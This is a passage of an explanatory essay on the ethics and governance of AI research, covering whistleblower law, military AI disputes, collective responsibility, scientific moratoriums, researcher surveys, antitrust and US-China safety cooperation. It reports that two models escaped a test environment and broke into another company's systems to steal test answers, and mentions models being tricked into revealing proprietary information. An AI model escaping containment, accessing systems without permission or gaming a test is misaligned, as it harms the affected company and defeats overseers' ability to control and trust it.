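| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers who assess or manage critical safety risks | Other staff, contractors, disclosures to the press |
| EU whistleblower directive | Covers breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026 | Current and former workers, contractors and job applicants | Purely military AI, classified information |
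| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A bill in a Senate committee since May 2025 | Current and former AI employees, if Congress passes it | Gives no protection yet |

SB 53 partly addresses the 2024 complaint, because the conduct that employees report need not be illegal. It protects covered employees who reasonably believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. They can report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. But the law does not protect an employee who goes to a journalist, as the people who spoke to Mills did. Its definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so a Google engineer worried about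 a lawful military use would get little help from it.

The European directive goes further by protecting people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent, and no employment contract can waive its protections. However, most of the employees in these disputes work in California or London, outside the EU. British law also voids contract terms that prevent protected disclosures, but a moral objection to a lawful contract may not count as a protected disclosure. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026) reports that Liguori told the BBC she could not, in principle, criticise Google for the rest of her life. She spoke anyway, on the grounds that describing facts is not criticism.

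The federal bill would cover disclosures to the government, including Congress, and targets restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements. Its six cosponsors come from both parties, but Legisletter's bill tracker, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, showed no movement by June 2026. That month two members of Congress proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Depending on its final wording, such a law could weaken California's protections before Congress passes federal ones.

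These laws mostly do not cover other pressures. An employee may stay quiet to keep unvested shares. An engineer on an H-1B work visa who quits generally has at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the United States. Someone with a security clearance can take concerns to an inspector general or to Congress's intelligence committees, but may go to prison for giving classified information to a newspaper. Colleagues without clearance may never learn how the military uses their model.

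### Researchers in China

Chinese researchers have fewer ways to object in public. Some of ChatBIT's developers worked for the army's research academy, where refusing an assignment could mean disobeying an order. Since 2024, a revised secrets law has also protected "work secrets", which are unclassified information that could do harm if leaked. A researcher on a government project may find it hard to tell which test results count as work secrets.

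The Chinese government encourages some whistleblowing. In 2019 its cabinet called for rewards and protection for insiders who report serious violations or major hidden dangers to regulators. Speaking to anyone else is riskier. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning fellow doctors about a new illness, which turned out to be COVID-19.

Chinese technology workers have protested together, but over their own working conditions. In 2019 many of them used the code-sharing site GitHub to campaign anonymously against working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week, and several Chinese browsers blocked the page. They have no independent union to join, because the law recognises only one official federation. The lack of public protest over military AI in China is therefore weak evidence that researchers there approve of it.

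### When the company itself refuses

The Pentagon responded to Anthropic's refusal by labelling the company a supply chain risk, which bars its products from Defense Department work. In August 2026 a judge in California found one such designation to be unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

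President Trump made the policy general on 5 June. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), companies must not be able to block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that American forces depend on. National security agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes these as companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year, and Breaking Defense reported that one could cover the National Security Agency's use of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

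There is a case for the rule, since a commander cannot rely on a system that its supplier might switch off during an operation. But a limit that both sides accept by contract before the system is used is different from a power to switch it off. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, written with Horowitz, former National Security Agency chief AI officer Vinh Nguyen argues that the memorandum does not settle who may set limits on lawful use, and that Congress should set them. Until it does, managers who give in to staff who object to military use risk losing all their company's national security contracts.

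### What protest has changed

Staff have had the most success when conceding cost the company little money and outsiders were watching. OpenAI could drop its non-disparagement terms without losing a customer. Google could give up Project Maven in 2018 because the Pentagon contract earned it only a few million dollars, whereas by 2026 the market for classified AI was worth tens of billions, according to The Next Web. OpenAI promised to renegotiate its Pentagon deal after a customer boycott as well as anger among staff.

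Employees have also lost bargaining power. A former Google engineer who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff and that the company had closed many of the internal mailing lists they had organised on. Google's rivals had accepted similar terms, so management could argue that refusing would achieve nothing. That argument worked, though it is no better an excuse for a company than for a researcher.

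Turner's theory about irreplaceable people remains largely untested. Dean publicly supported Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, but there is no public sign that he threatened to leave if Google signed its own contract. He left by August and did not publicly give the contract as his reason. Google's chief executive tried to keep him, which suggests he had leverage, but by then the contract was more than three months old.

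## Responsibilities that only a profession can meet

AI researchers acting together might be able to exercise restraint that no single engineer or company can. But they have no common employer, membership list or vote, so it is unclear whether they can have obligations as a group.

### A model built by hundreds of people

In a 1980 article about public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands. Suppose 400 people build a model that later helps a user make nerve gas. One team included chemistry papers in the training data because most questions about chemistry are harmless. Another trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and assumed that the data team had removed the worst material. The testers wanted a month but got a week, and they found nothing alarming. The manager who set the launch date read only a summary of their report. Each relied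 on someone else, and perhaps none was reckless, but together they released a dangerous model that hardly anyone had checked.

Thompson thought that blaming whoever is in charge was too simple, because that person may not have known what subordinates did. He also rejected blaming the organisation as a whole, because that gives no individual a reason to behave differently. He wanted to ask what each person knew and could have done, and in a later article he added that some people should answer for how the organisation is designed. In the example, whoever set up a process that gave testers only a week and lost their doubts in a summary deserves much of the blame.

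That works inside a company because a company, unlike the field of AI research, was designed by someone. If ten laboratories each publish one harmless-looking part of a method for removing the safeguards from models, no one is responsible for reading the ten papers together.

### Whether an unorganised group can have duties

The philosopher Stephanie Collins thinks that a group can have duties only if it is organised. Politi's *The collective responsibilities of science* describes her three conditions: members must commit themselves to the group's decisions, the group must have a way of deciding that takes account of members' views without simply adding them up, and members must carry out the decisions on the group's behalf. OpenAI meets these conditions, but AI researchers as a whole do not. On this view, AI researchers cannot collectively fail in a duty to stop a dangerous project, because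 they have no collective duties.

Individuals may still have a duty to create the group. Politi describes a case in which the wind sweeps twelve children out to sea while three parents stand on the beach. Each parent could swim out and save one child, but any two could launch a boat and save all twelve. No parent can be at fault for failing to launch the boat alone, but each can be at fault for not calling to the others. Frank Hindriks, another philosopher, divides the duty into two steps. People must first mobilise one another, and the group has a duty to prevent the harm only after they have formed it.

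Tens of thousands of researchers cannot see one another as three parents can, and each may reasonably think that one more voice will change nothing. By that reasoning, a duty shared by everyone binds no one. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong agrees that nobody is obliged to contribute in such cases, while Shelly Kagan holds that everybody is, even if the effort is bound to fail. Hindriks holds that people must contribute when the prospect of success is good enough. Politi observes that this puts the duty to mobilise mainly on established scientists, because colleagues will come to a meeting called by a famous professor but not to one called by a junior researcher with an article due.

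Hindriks's answer is the most plausible of the three, but it could excuse everyone except a few famous people. Collins prevents this by giving ordinary members the smaller duty of checking that whoever took on a task is doing it, and stepping in if not. A junior researcher need not draft a safety standard, but should notice if the senior colleagues who promised one never produce it.

### Codes, moratoriums and joint statements

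A code of ethics gives a profession standing rules for its daily work. The Association for Computing Machinery, the largest society of computer scientists, tells its members to avoid harm and to report signs of risk. Such rules are too general to settle hard cases and may not affect decisions in easy ones. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 168 software developers and students a series of ethical dilemmas and asked some of them to consider the association's code. The code had no observable effect on their decisions.

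A moratorium is an agreement to stop a named kind of work for a time. It is specific enough for others to check, but it requires more sacrifice from participants than a code does, and it can fail if one laboratory carries on. A joint statement requires almost no sacrifice and binds nobody. It mainly helps people who are privately worried discover how many others are too. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave this as a reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement by employees of frontier companies.

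The philosopher Janet Kourany compares scientists to workers who can do little alone but a great deal through a union. If the whole community refused to do a certain kind of research, it could control whether that research happens. Politi replies that unions succeed because they have an internal structure, with representatives who negotiate for the rest. The biologists who took up gene splicing in the 1970s had a committee, though not a union.

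### Asilomar, 1974 to 1976

In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter on behalf of a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The pause would last until after an international meeting on the dangers.

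At that meeting, held at Asilomar in February 1975, the participants replaced the pause with rules that set a level of containment for each type of experiment according to its estimated risk. Low-risk work needed little more than good laboratory practice, while the riskiest needed sealed rooms with filtered air. Scientists could also use bacteria so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. The participants postponed a few experiments indefinitely, such as copying genes from the most dangerous germs. The US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into detailed guidelines in 1976 and made its grants conditional on them. It relaxed the guidelines over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

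As far as anyone knows, every laboratory kept to the pause. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and most depended on public grants. Stanley Cohen had developed one of the essential tools, a ring of bacterial DNA for carrying foreign genes, and he supplied it only to colleagues who promised not to use it for the hazardous work. The pause was also narrow and short, and the people who asked for it gave up experiments of their own. Competition soon made restraint harder. In 1977 a team in San Francisco that was racing to isolate the gene for rat insulin broke the new guidelines by using a carrier the government had not yet certified.

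The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause. The next year, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of residents to study them. After several months, the panel let the work go ahead with extra precautions. Its members were not molecular biologists, so their success is good evidence that the public could have taken part from the beginning. Berg defended the narrow agenda by arguing that a broader one would have prevented agreement in the few days available. He may well have been right, but nobody went on to organise a comparable meeting on the subjects left out.

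### Mirror life since December 2024

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such an organism might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check. The group, which included some who had been working towards mirror cells, asked researchers not to try to make a mirror bacterium, and funders not to pay for it, unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe.

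Berg's group paused experiments that laboratories could already do, and looked for a way to resume them. The scientists who were worried about mirror life acted when the organism was probably at least a decade away, and many hope nobody will ever make it. They published a technical report of about 300 pages for others to criticise, then discussed it at open conferences with ethicists and policy specialists. Giving up mirror bacteria is easy because no company sells a product that depends on them. Deciding where research should stop is harder. Mirror-image molecules could be used to make long-lasting drugs, and scientists disagree about whether to allow work on a mirror ribosome, which would mass-produce mirror proteins but also bring a mirror cell closer.

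AI researchers missed the equivalent moment. Leading companies already use AI to do much of their research, and they make money from the results.

### Statements about AI from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit group, published a letter that called on all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to step in if they would not. Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and eventually more than 30,000 others signed. No leading company paused, and in July Musk announced an AI company of his own. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field. The statement put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. It helped make the subject respectable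 among politicians but did not call for any specific action.

The October 2025 statement on superintelligence was far more demanding. It called for a ban on developing AI that surpasses people at essentially all mental work, until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. According to Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development*, more than 850 public figures signed, again including Hinton and Bengio. No government has imposed such a ban.

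Two statements followed in July 2026. *We Must Act Now*, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) announced on 13 July, called for urgent preparation for the effects of much more powerful AI on workers and firms. Its signatories were economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates. *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta signed it. *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, as saying that they did not want a pause, only the option of one later with a third party's support.

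Senior executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk and *Pacing the Frontier*, neither of which required their companies to stop anything. They did not sign the 2023 pause letter or the call for a ban. A long list of signatures is therefore weak evidence that a company will accept a limit. *Pacing the Frontier* is the most promising of these statements because its signatories, like Berg's group, do the work they want to be able to slow. But Berg's group named the experiments to stop, whereas the AI employees asked the US government to help develop the tools for stopping.

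### What surveys of researchers show

Signatories select themselves, so surveys are a better guide to what the profession thinks. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in the latest survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and found disagreement about whether faster or slower progress would be better, though most wanted more research on safety. Opinion may have shifted after three years of rapid progress, and the two surveys may also have reached different kinds of people.

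O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked most directly about responsibility. Two-thirds of the researchers agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects. This contradicts Bridgman's view, though some may have been thinking of their employers rather than themselves. About half also thought that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, a belief that makes it easy to see one's own restraint as pointless.

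In mid-2024, the team invited 99,516 authors of AI papers to take the survey and analysed 4,260 replies, or 4.3 percent of the number invited. Its stated response rate of 7.6 percent is higher because it counts everyone who began the survey. More than three-quarters of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so the survey provides little evidence about the companies that build frontier models.

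Only 3 percent named existential risk, meaning catastrophic or irreversible harm to humanity, as their main worry, while about a fifth named malicious use or misuse. Half of the researchers in the 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5 percent or more. The two results are compatible, since a person can fear a small chance of extinction and still worry more about fraud. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI association, refused to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions assumed an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, that 15 percent of those contacted took part, and that people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median of 5 percent. This is a good reply to the charge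 that worried people skewed the sample, but it does not show that researchers can estimate the chance of such a disaster.

A smaller study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, and let them revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. The experts assigned most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and considered users and the public the most vulnerable. They ranked competition between developers among the most severe of 24 risks, and estimated a 16.6 percent chance that it would lead to catastrophe within five years if nobody took new precautions. Their view of competition matches what the companies' employees wrote in July, although experts on AI risk are not a representative sample of AI researchers.

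Differences over which dangers matter most make a common rule for AI research harder to write. Berg's colleagues agreed that the danger was an escaped microbe and argued about how likely an escape was. AI researchers who worry most about disinformation want to stop different work from those who worry most about losing control of AI.

### Employers, newcomers and licences

The biologists who joined the 1974 moratorium mostly chose their own experiments. An engineer at an AI company who joins a moratorium may be refusing an instruction, and the company can give the task to someone else. A profession's moratorium on frontier training therefore needs the consent of a few companies as much as the consent of their staff.

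A pact among leading researchers could slow frontier development, because training a frontier model costs too much for newcomers to replace the companies that stop, at least for a while. But it could have little effect on how people modify open-weight models already in circulation. Barriers to entry are low for this work, and the people who do it may never have belonged to a professional society or attended a conference.

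A computer scientist expelled from a professional society can keep working, whereas a doctor who loses a licence must stop practising. Licensing would give a code of ethics some force, but it has had little success in computing. American engineering boards introduced a licensing exam in software engineering in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Examiners would also struggle to keep up with AI methods, and established companies might use the requirement to keep out competitors. Licensing only the few people who approve the release of a frontier model would avoid most of these problems. This would resemble the rule that a licensed engineer must sign the plans for a bridge but not every drawing.

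### Competition law

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, and good motives are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a rule in the National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics that barred members from bidding against one another on price. The society said that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The court held that the society could not defend a restriction by arguing that competition itself was harmful. The biologists at Asilomar ran little risk of such a case, because most of them did not sell products or services.

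AI companies are competitors, so an agreement among them to slow down can be challenged under antitrust law. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California. They hope to represent paying subscribers across the country, and argue that an agreement to progress more slowly gives subscribers less for their money. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they date the start of the alleged plan to a July statement. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself,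 or ask the government for regulation or an exemption. They object to competitors agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and four leaders who praise the same idea in public have not necessarily made one. The companies also acted differently from one another afterwards. Anthropic postponed a training run, for example, while Google DeepMind advertised how much its model had gained from improving itself. But the suit could discourage cooperation even if it fails. A company that loses an antitrust case can owe three times the damage it caused, so lawyers may advise executives not to discuss pacing at all. American courts generally protect joint petitions to the government, so researchers take much less legal risk by petitioning together than by agreeing on limits among themselves.

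Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for a waiver before starting work. President Trump, whose administration would have to grant the waiver, rejected the calls for regulation.

Even without a waiver, regulators could issue guidance on which conversations they consider lawful. In 2014, for example, the two federal antitrust agencies announced that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks without breaking the law. Similar guidance on AI could approve the exchange of test results and warnings about dangerous behaviour, while leaving agreements on training schedules or release dates open to challenge. This would help with much routine safety work but not with a joint slowdown. It also would not bind private plaintiffs like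 the four subscribers, and only an act of Congress could reliably keep them out of court.

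## Why rival states might cooperate on AI safety, and what holds them back

Even a lawful pact among American companies would not bind Chinese developers. A slowdown or a common safety rule would eventually need the consent of governments competing over the technology. Rival governments have cooperated on dangerous technology before. Whether they should cooperate on AI depends on how much of the danger they share and how much one side would strengthen the other by helping to reduce it.

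### The argument from mutual interest

The case for limited cooperation runs as follows:

1. Some AI accidents, and some misuse of AI, do harm across borders.
2. Each state therefore gains when its rival's systems become safer.
3. States can share some safety knowledge without giving a rival any advantage.
4. So limited cooperation on safety serves both states.

Few governments dispute that AI can do harm across borders. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from a security policy centre in Geneva, finds the same four fears in the policies of rival powers: cyberattacks on vital systems, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators cannot control. The last is the most debated. This agreement is encouraging but commits governments to little, since they can fear the same things and still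 disagree about how likely they are.

The argument that each state gains from a safer rival applies only to accidents and misuse whose harm spreads across borders. If an AI system in a Chinese hospital misreads scans, patients in China suffer and the United States loses nothing. A cynical American official might even welcome the damage to a competitor's reputation. But if a model in either country helps someone make a contagious virus, people in both countries could catch it.

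Most of the disagreement is about whether states can share safety knowledge without capability leakage, the unintended transfer of competitive or military advantage through cooperation. For example, a government that explains how it stops a model from helping hackers may also reveal how well the model can hack.

### Weighing the benefit against the leak

Suppose a serious AI accident in China would cost China and the United States 100 points each. The chance of one is 10 percent, and an American laboratory has a method that would cut it to 7 percent. Chinese accidents then cost the United States an average of 7 points instead of 10, so sharing the method is worth 3 points to the Americans before they count any leakage. (These numbers are invented, and the same sums apply if China has the method.)

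Sharing leaves the United States 2 points better off if it loses 1 point from the leak, but 2 points worse off if it loses 5. In the second case, it should keep the method to itself unless China offers something valuable in return.

China might also respond to safer models by supervising them less. If the risk then climbs back to 9 percent, sharing gains the United States only 1 point, and even the smaller leak cancels that gain. If China becomes so confident that the risk reaches 11 percent, the United States ends up 2 points worse off. This is a known problem in the theory of technology races. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can increase the danger because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

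The size of the possible disaster matters even more. If an accident would do 1,000 points of harm instead of 100, the same method is worth 30 points, and losing 5 to a leak hardly matters. This explains why people who expect catastrophes tend to favour sharing, while people who expect ordinary accidents worry more about the leak. But many who expect catastrophes also think advanced AI will decide the balance of power, which makes a leak more damaging too.

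### Which areas suit rivals

Leakage depends on what the two sides work on together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, suggest asking four questions about any joint project:

- Would it make the world's most advanced AI more capable, as a side effect?
- Would it help the rival catch up or pull ahead?
- Would it expose other secrets, such as weak points in a country's power grid?
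- Would it give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a secret way into shared software?

They apply these questions to four areas of research.

| Area | Example | Main danger | Suitability for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Checking how much computing power a company used to train a model | Inspectors see other secrets, or a rival builds in a way to cheat | Better |
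| Protocols and standards | A common definition of an AI incident | A state shapes the standard to favour its own companies | Better |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers for safety research | A partner uses them to build more capable or harmful systems | Worse |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | Testers reveal how to bring out dangerous abilities | Worse |

Verification suits cooperation between rivals because it checks a claim that one side has already made, so it need not reveal much else. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let one another's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. Rivals could guard against hidden flaws in a verification method by developing it in public and paying outsiders to find mistakes. Working together on protocols would also reveal little, because protocols mostly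 consist of common knowledge.

Evaluations are riskier because a good tester tries to get the best possible performance from a model. Telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers have since built that instruction into their products. A precise test of a dangerous ability also lets anyone who wants that ability measure their progress towards it. Tests for false or biased content carry much less risk. Bucknall and colleagues do not tell rivals to avoid evaluations altogether, and the safety institutes of friendly countries already test some models together.

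These ratings are judgements, and Bucknall and colleagues deliberately leave open how much good cooperation in each area would do. The safest topics may also be the least useful. Agreeing on a common definition of an incident would reveal no sensitive information, but it wouldn't prevent any accidents by itself. A reliable way to stop models from helping with biological weapons could prevent a disaster, but explaining it might reveal which biological knowledge is dangerous. Verification looks the most promising because it is fairly safe to work on and many larger agreements would depend on it.

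### Locks for bombs and a joint experiment

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities, so better Soviet locks made Americans safer. The early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

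The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared American successes and failures in sharing nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. According to Hatz's summary, the outcome depended on how complex the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other. One side can describe a simple device and leave the other to build it, but a complex one requires engineers from both countries to work closely together, which risks exposing secrets.

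After the Soviet Union collapsed, American and Russian weapons scientists worked together for years to protect Russia's nuclear material from theft. A smaller programme with Chinese weapons laboratories ended in the late 1990s, amid accusations in Congress that China had stolen American weapon designs. These few cases suggest, but do not prove, that rivals should begin with safety measures that one side can explain in a document, such as a procedure for reporting AI incidents. Measures that require engineers to examine each other's models would need more trust first.

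The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 dealt with a different problem, how to check that a country was keeping its promise. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they had not ratified it. Washington suspected the Soviets of exceeding the limit, and the two governments disagreed about how to measure an explosion. The Americans wanted to lower a cable into a hole near the bomb and measure how quickly the shock wave crushed it. The Soviets preferred seismic readings taken far away.

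In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. Each side learned how large the other's explosion was without learning how its bomb worked. In 1990 the governments agreed on detailed rules for verifying compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which came into force that December.

This is a good model for research on checking compliance with AI agreements, because the two countries tested the method before either had to depend on it. But the experiment took place fourteen years after they signed the treaty, when relations were already improving quickly. The experiment shows that scientists can help complete an agreement governments want, but it doesn't show that scientists can bring one about by themselves.

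### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collected the usual objections to doing so. Unlike nuclear weapons, AI has uses throughout the economy. Private companies do much of the research, the technology changes quickly, and experts disagree about its dangers. AI is also hard to detect. Other countries can detect the tremors from a nuclear explosion, but a dangerous training run may look from outside like any other work in a data centre. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments cannot easily count AI systems as they count planes or missiles.

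The comparison with bomb locks also fails because a method that makes an AI agent more reliable makes it more useful, so its owner will probably give it more work and more freedom. In the worked example, the added work and freedom bring the risk back up to 9 or 11 percent. A lock made a warhead safer but no more destructive, and it gave the Soviet Union no reason to build more warheads.

Hatz replies that differences between the nuclear and AI cases can be instructive too, since they can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is true, but it helps more with rejecting proposals than with finding one that works.

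### The sceptics' case

Sceptics about cooperation say that safety and capability are too closely linked to separate. Their best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind they preferred. This makes harmful answers less likely, but it also makes the model follow instructions better, which is what customers pay for. Armies also want systems that do exactly what their commanders intend. The more a safety method improves control over a model, the more military value it is likely to have.

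Bucknall and colleagues also say that nobody can yet check the promises that matter. They say methods for verifying how companies use AI chips are at an early stage, and mathematical proofs of safe behaviour are inadequate for language models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) try to solve this problem in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, and they assume that the United States and China will not trust each other. Under their proposal, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. They think this is practical because frontier development needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, but they admit that inspections could leak sensitive information. Governments would therefore still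 need some trust in each other to set up the system.

A lead over rivals may make AI development safer. A developer that is a year ahead can stop to fix a dangerous fault with less fear of losing its position than one that is a week ahead. In Stafford and colleagues' model, too, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. If cooperation helps the weaker side catch up, it could make both sides more reckless. On this view, the United States should protect its lead and use the extra time to be careful.

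This is the sceptics' most serious argument, but it depends on having a lead large enough to use. Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. By December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the public frontier. A lead also makes the world safer only if the leader is willing to slow down, and an American company that slows down may be overtaken by another American company as well as a Chinese one.

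The sceptics argue persuasively against sharing training methods and detailed tests of dangerous abilities. Their case is much weaker against sharing a warning that an agent has escaped from its test environment, because the warning need not explain how the agent's developers built it.

### The argument over racing

Some people conclude that the United States should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before China does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum trace this view to four assumptions:

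- AGI is achievable soon.
- It would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world.
- National security depends on who gets that advantage.
- A rival is already racing or probably will.

Supporters of racing add that slowing AI development would slow safety research, because safety researchers need advanced models to study and can use them as assistants. This is a drawback of restraint, particularly now that AI does a growing share of research.

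Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first argue against racing even if the assumptions behind it are true. They say that the winner might lose control of its own AI, and that a country that expects its enemy's AGI to dominate the world has a reason to attack before the enemy can finish it. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States could lose the race. They also note that some analysts think spies could quickly erase any advantage.

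If these dangers are serious enough, a state's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Under the payoffs that supporters of racing assume, racing is better whatever the rival does, so no assurance about the rival's plans could persuade a state to stop. But suppose the dangers reduce the value of racing alone from 4 points to 2, the same as when both sides race. A state that holds back still gets 3 points if its rival also holds back and none if the rival races. Holding back is then better if the chance that the rival will also hold back is greater than two-thirds.

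The exact threshold means little because the numbers are illustrative, but it matters a lot whether the supporters or the critics of racing are right about the danger. If the critics are right, reliably checking what the rival is doing could be enough to make restraint sensible for both sides. If the supporters are right, each side would still want to race after checking, so an agreement would also need penalties or rewards.

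Rendall and colleagues doubt that China has yet decided to join an AI race. In the United States, by contrast, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in 2024, and President Trump says that whoever wins AI wins. If Rendall and colleagues are right, the United States could create the competitor it fears by racing. But governments can hide or change their intentions, so Washington will be reluctant to rely on this judgement while Chinese models keep improving.

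### The fear of a permanent American lead

Chinese critics worry that safety rules could make the American lead permanent. For example, if countries agreed never again to train a model as large as today's largest, the country that already had such models could keep using them, while others could never build their own.

This fear has a precedent. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, proposing that an international body control nuclear raw materials and have a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They contrast it with the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the weapons from more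 countries. They doubt that the major powers will reach a broad agreement on AI until those powers have a similar understanding of what would make them all secure.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) is a World Internet Conference report led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, with most contributors from Chinese institutions. It accepts that no country can escape the risks of AI. But it objects to countries seeking strategic advantage through export controls and "technological blockades", and argues that such zero-sum thinking makes other countries less able and less willing to cooperate on safety. An official in Beijing who hears an American safety proposal will naturally connect it with American controls on the sale of advanced chips to China.

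The objection is strong against rules that limit the size of models or decide which countries may have the technology, but weak against a duty to warn other governments about a dangerous accident, which would apply equally to the leader and the follower. Some Americans have the opposite fear about a general halt. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their own proposal. Both countries could therefore refuse the same halt because each expects it to favour the other.

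### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, which costs less than developing the same abilities from scratch. In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mostly Chinese groups of using distillation to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He said the groups used proxy accounts to hide their identities and tricked the models into revealing proprietary information.

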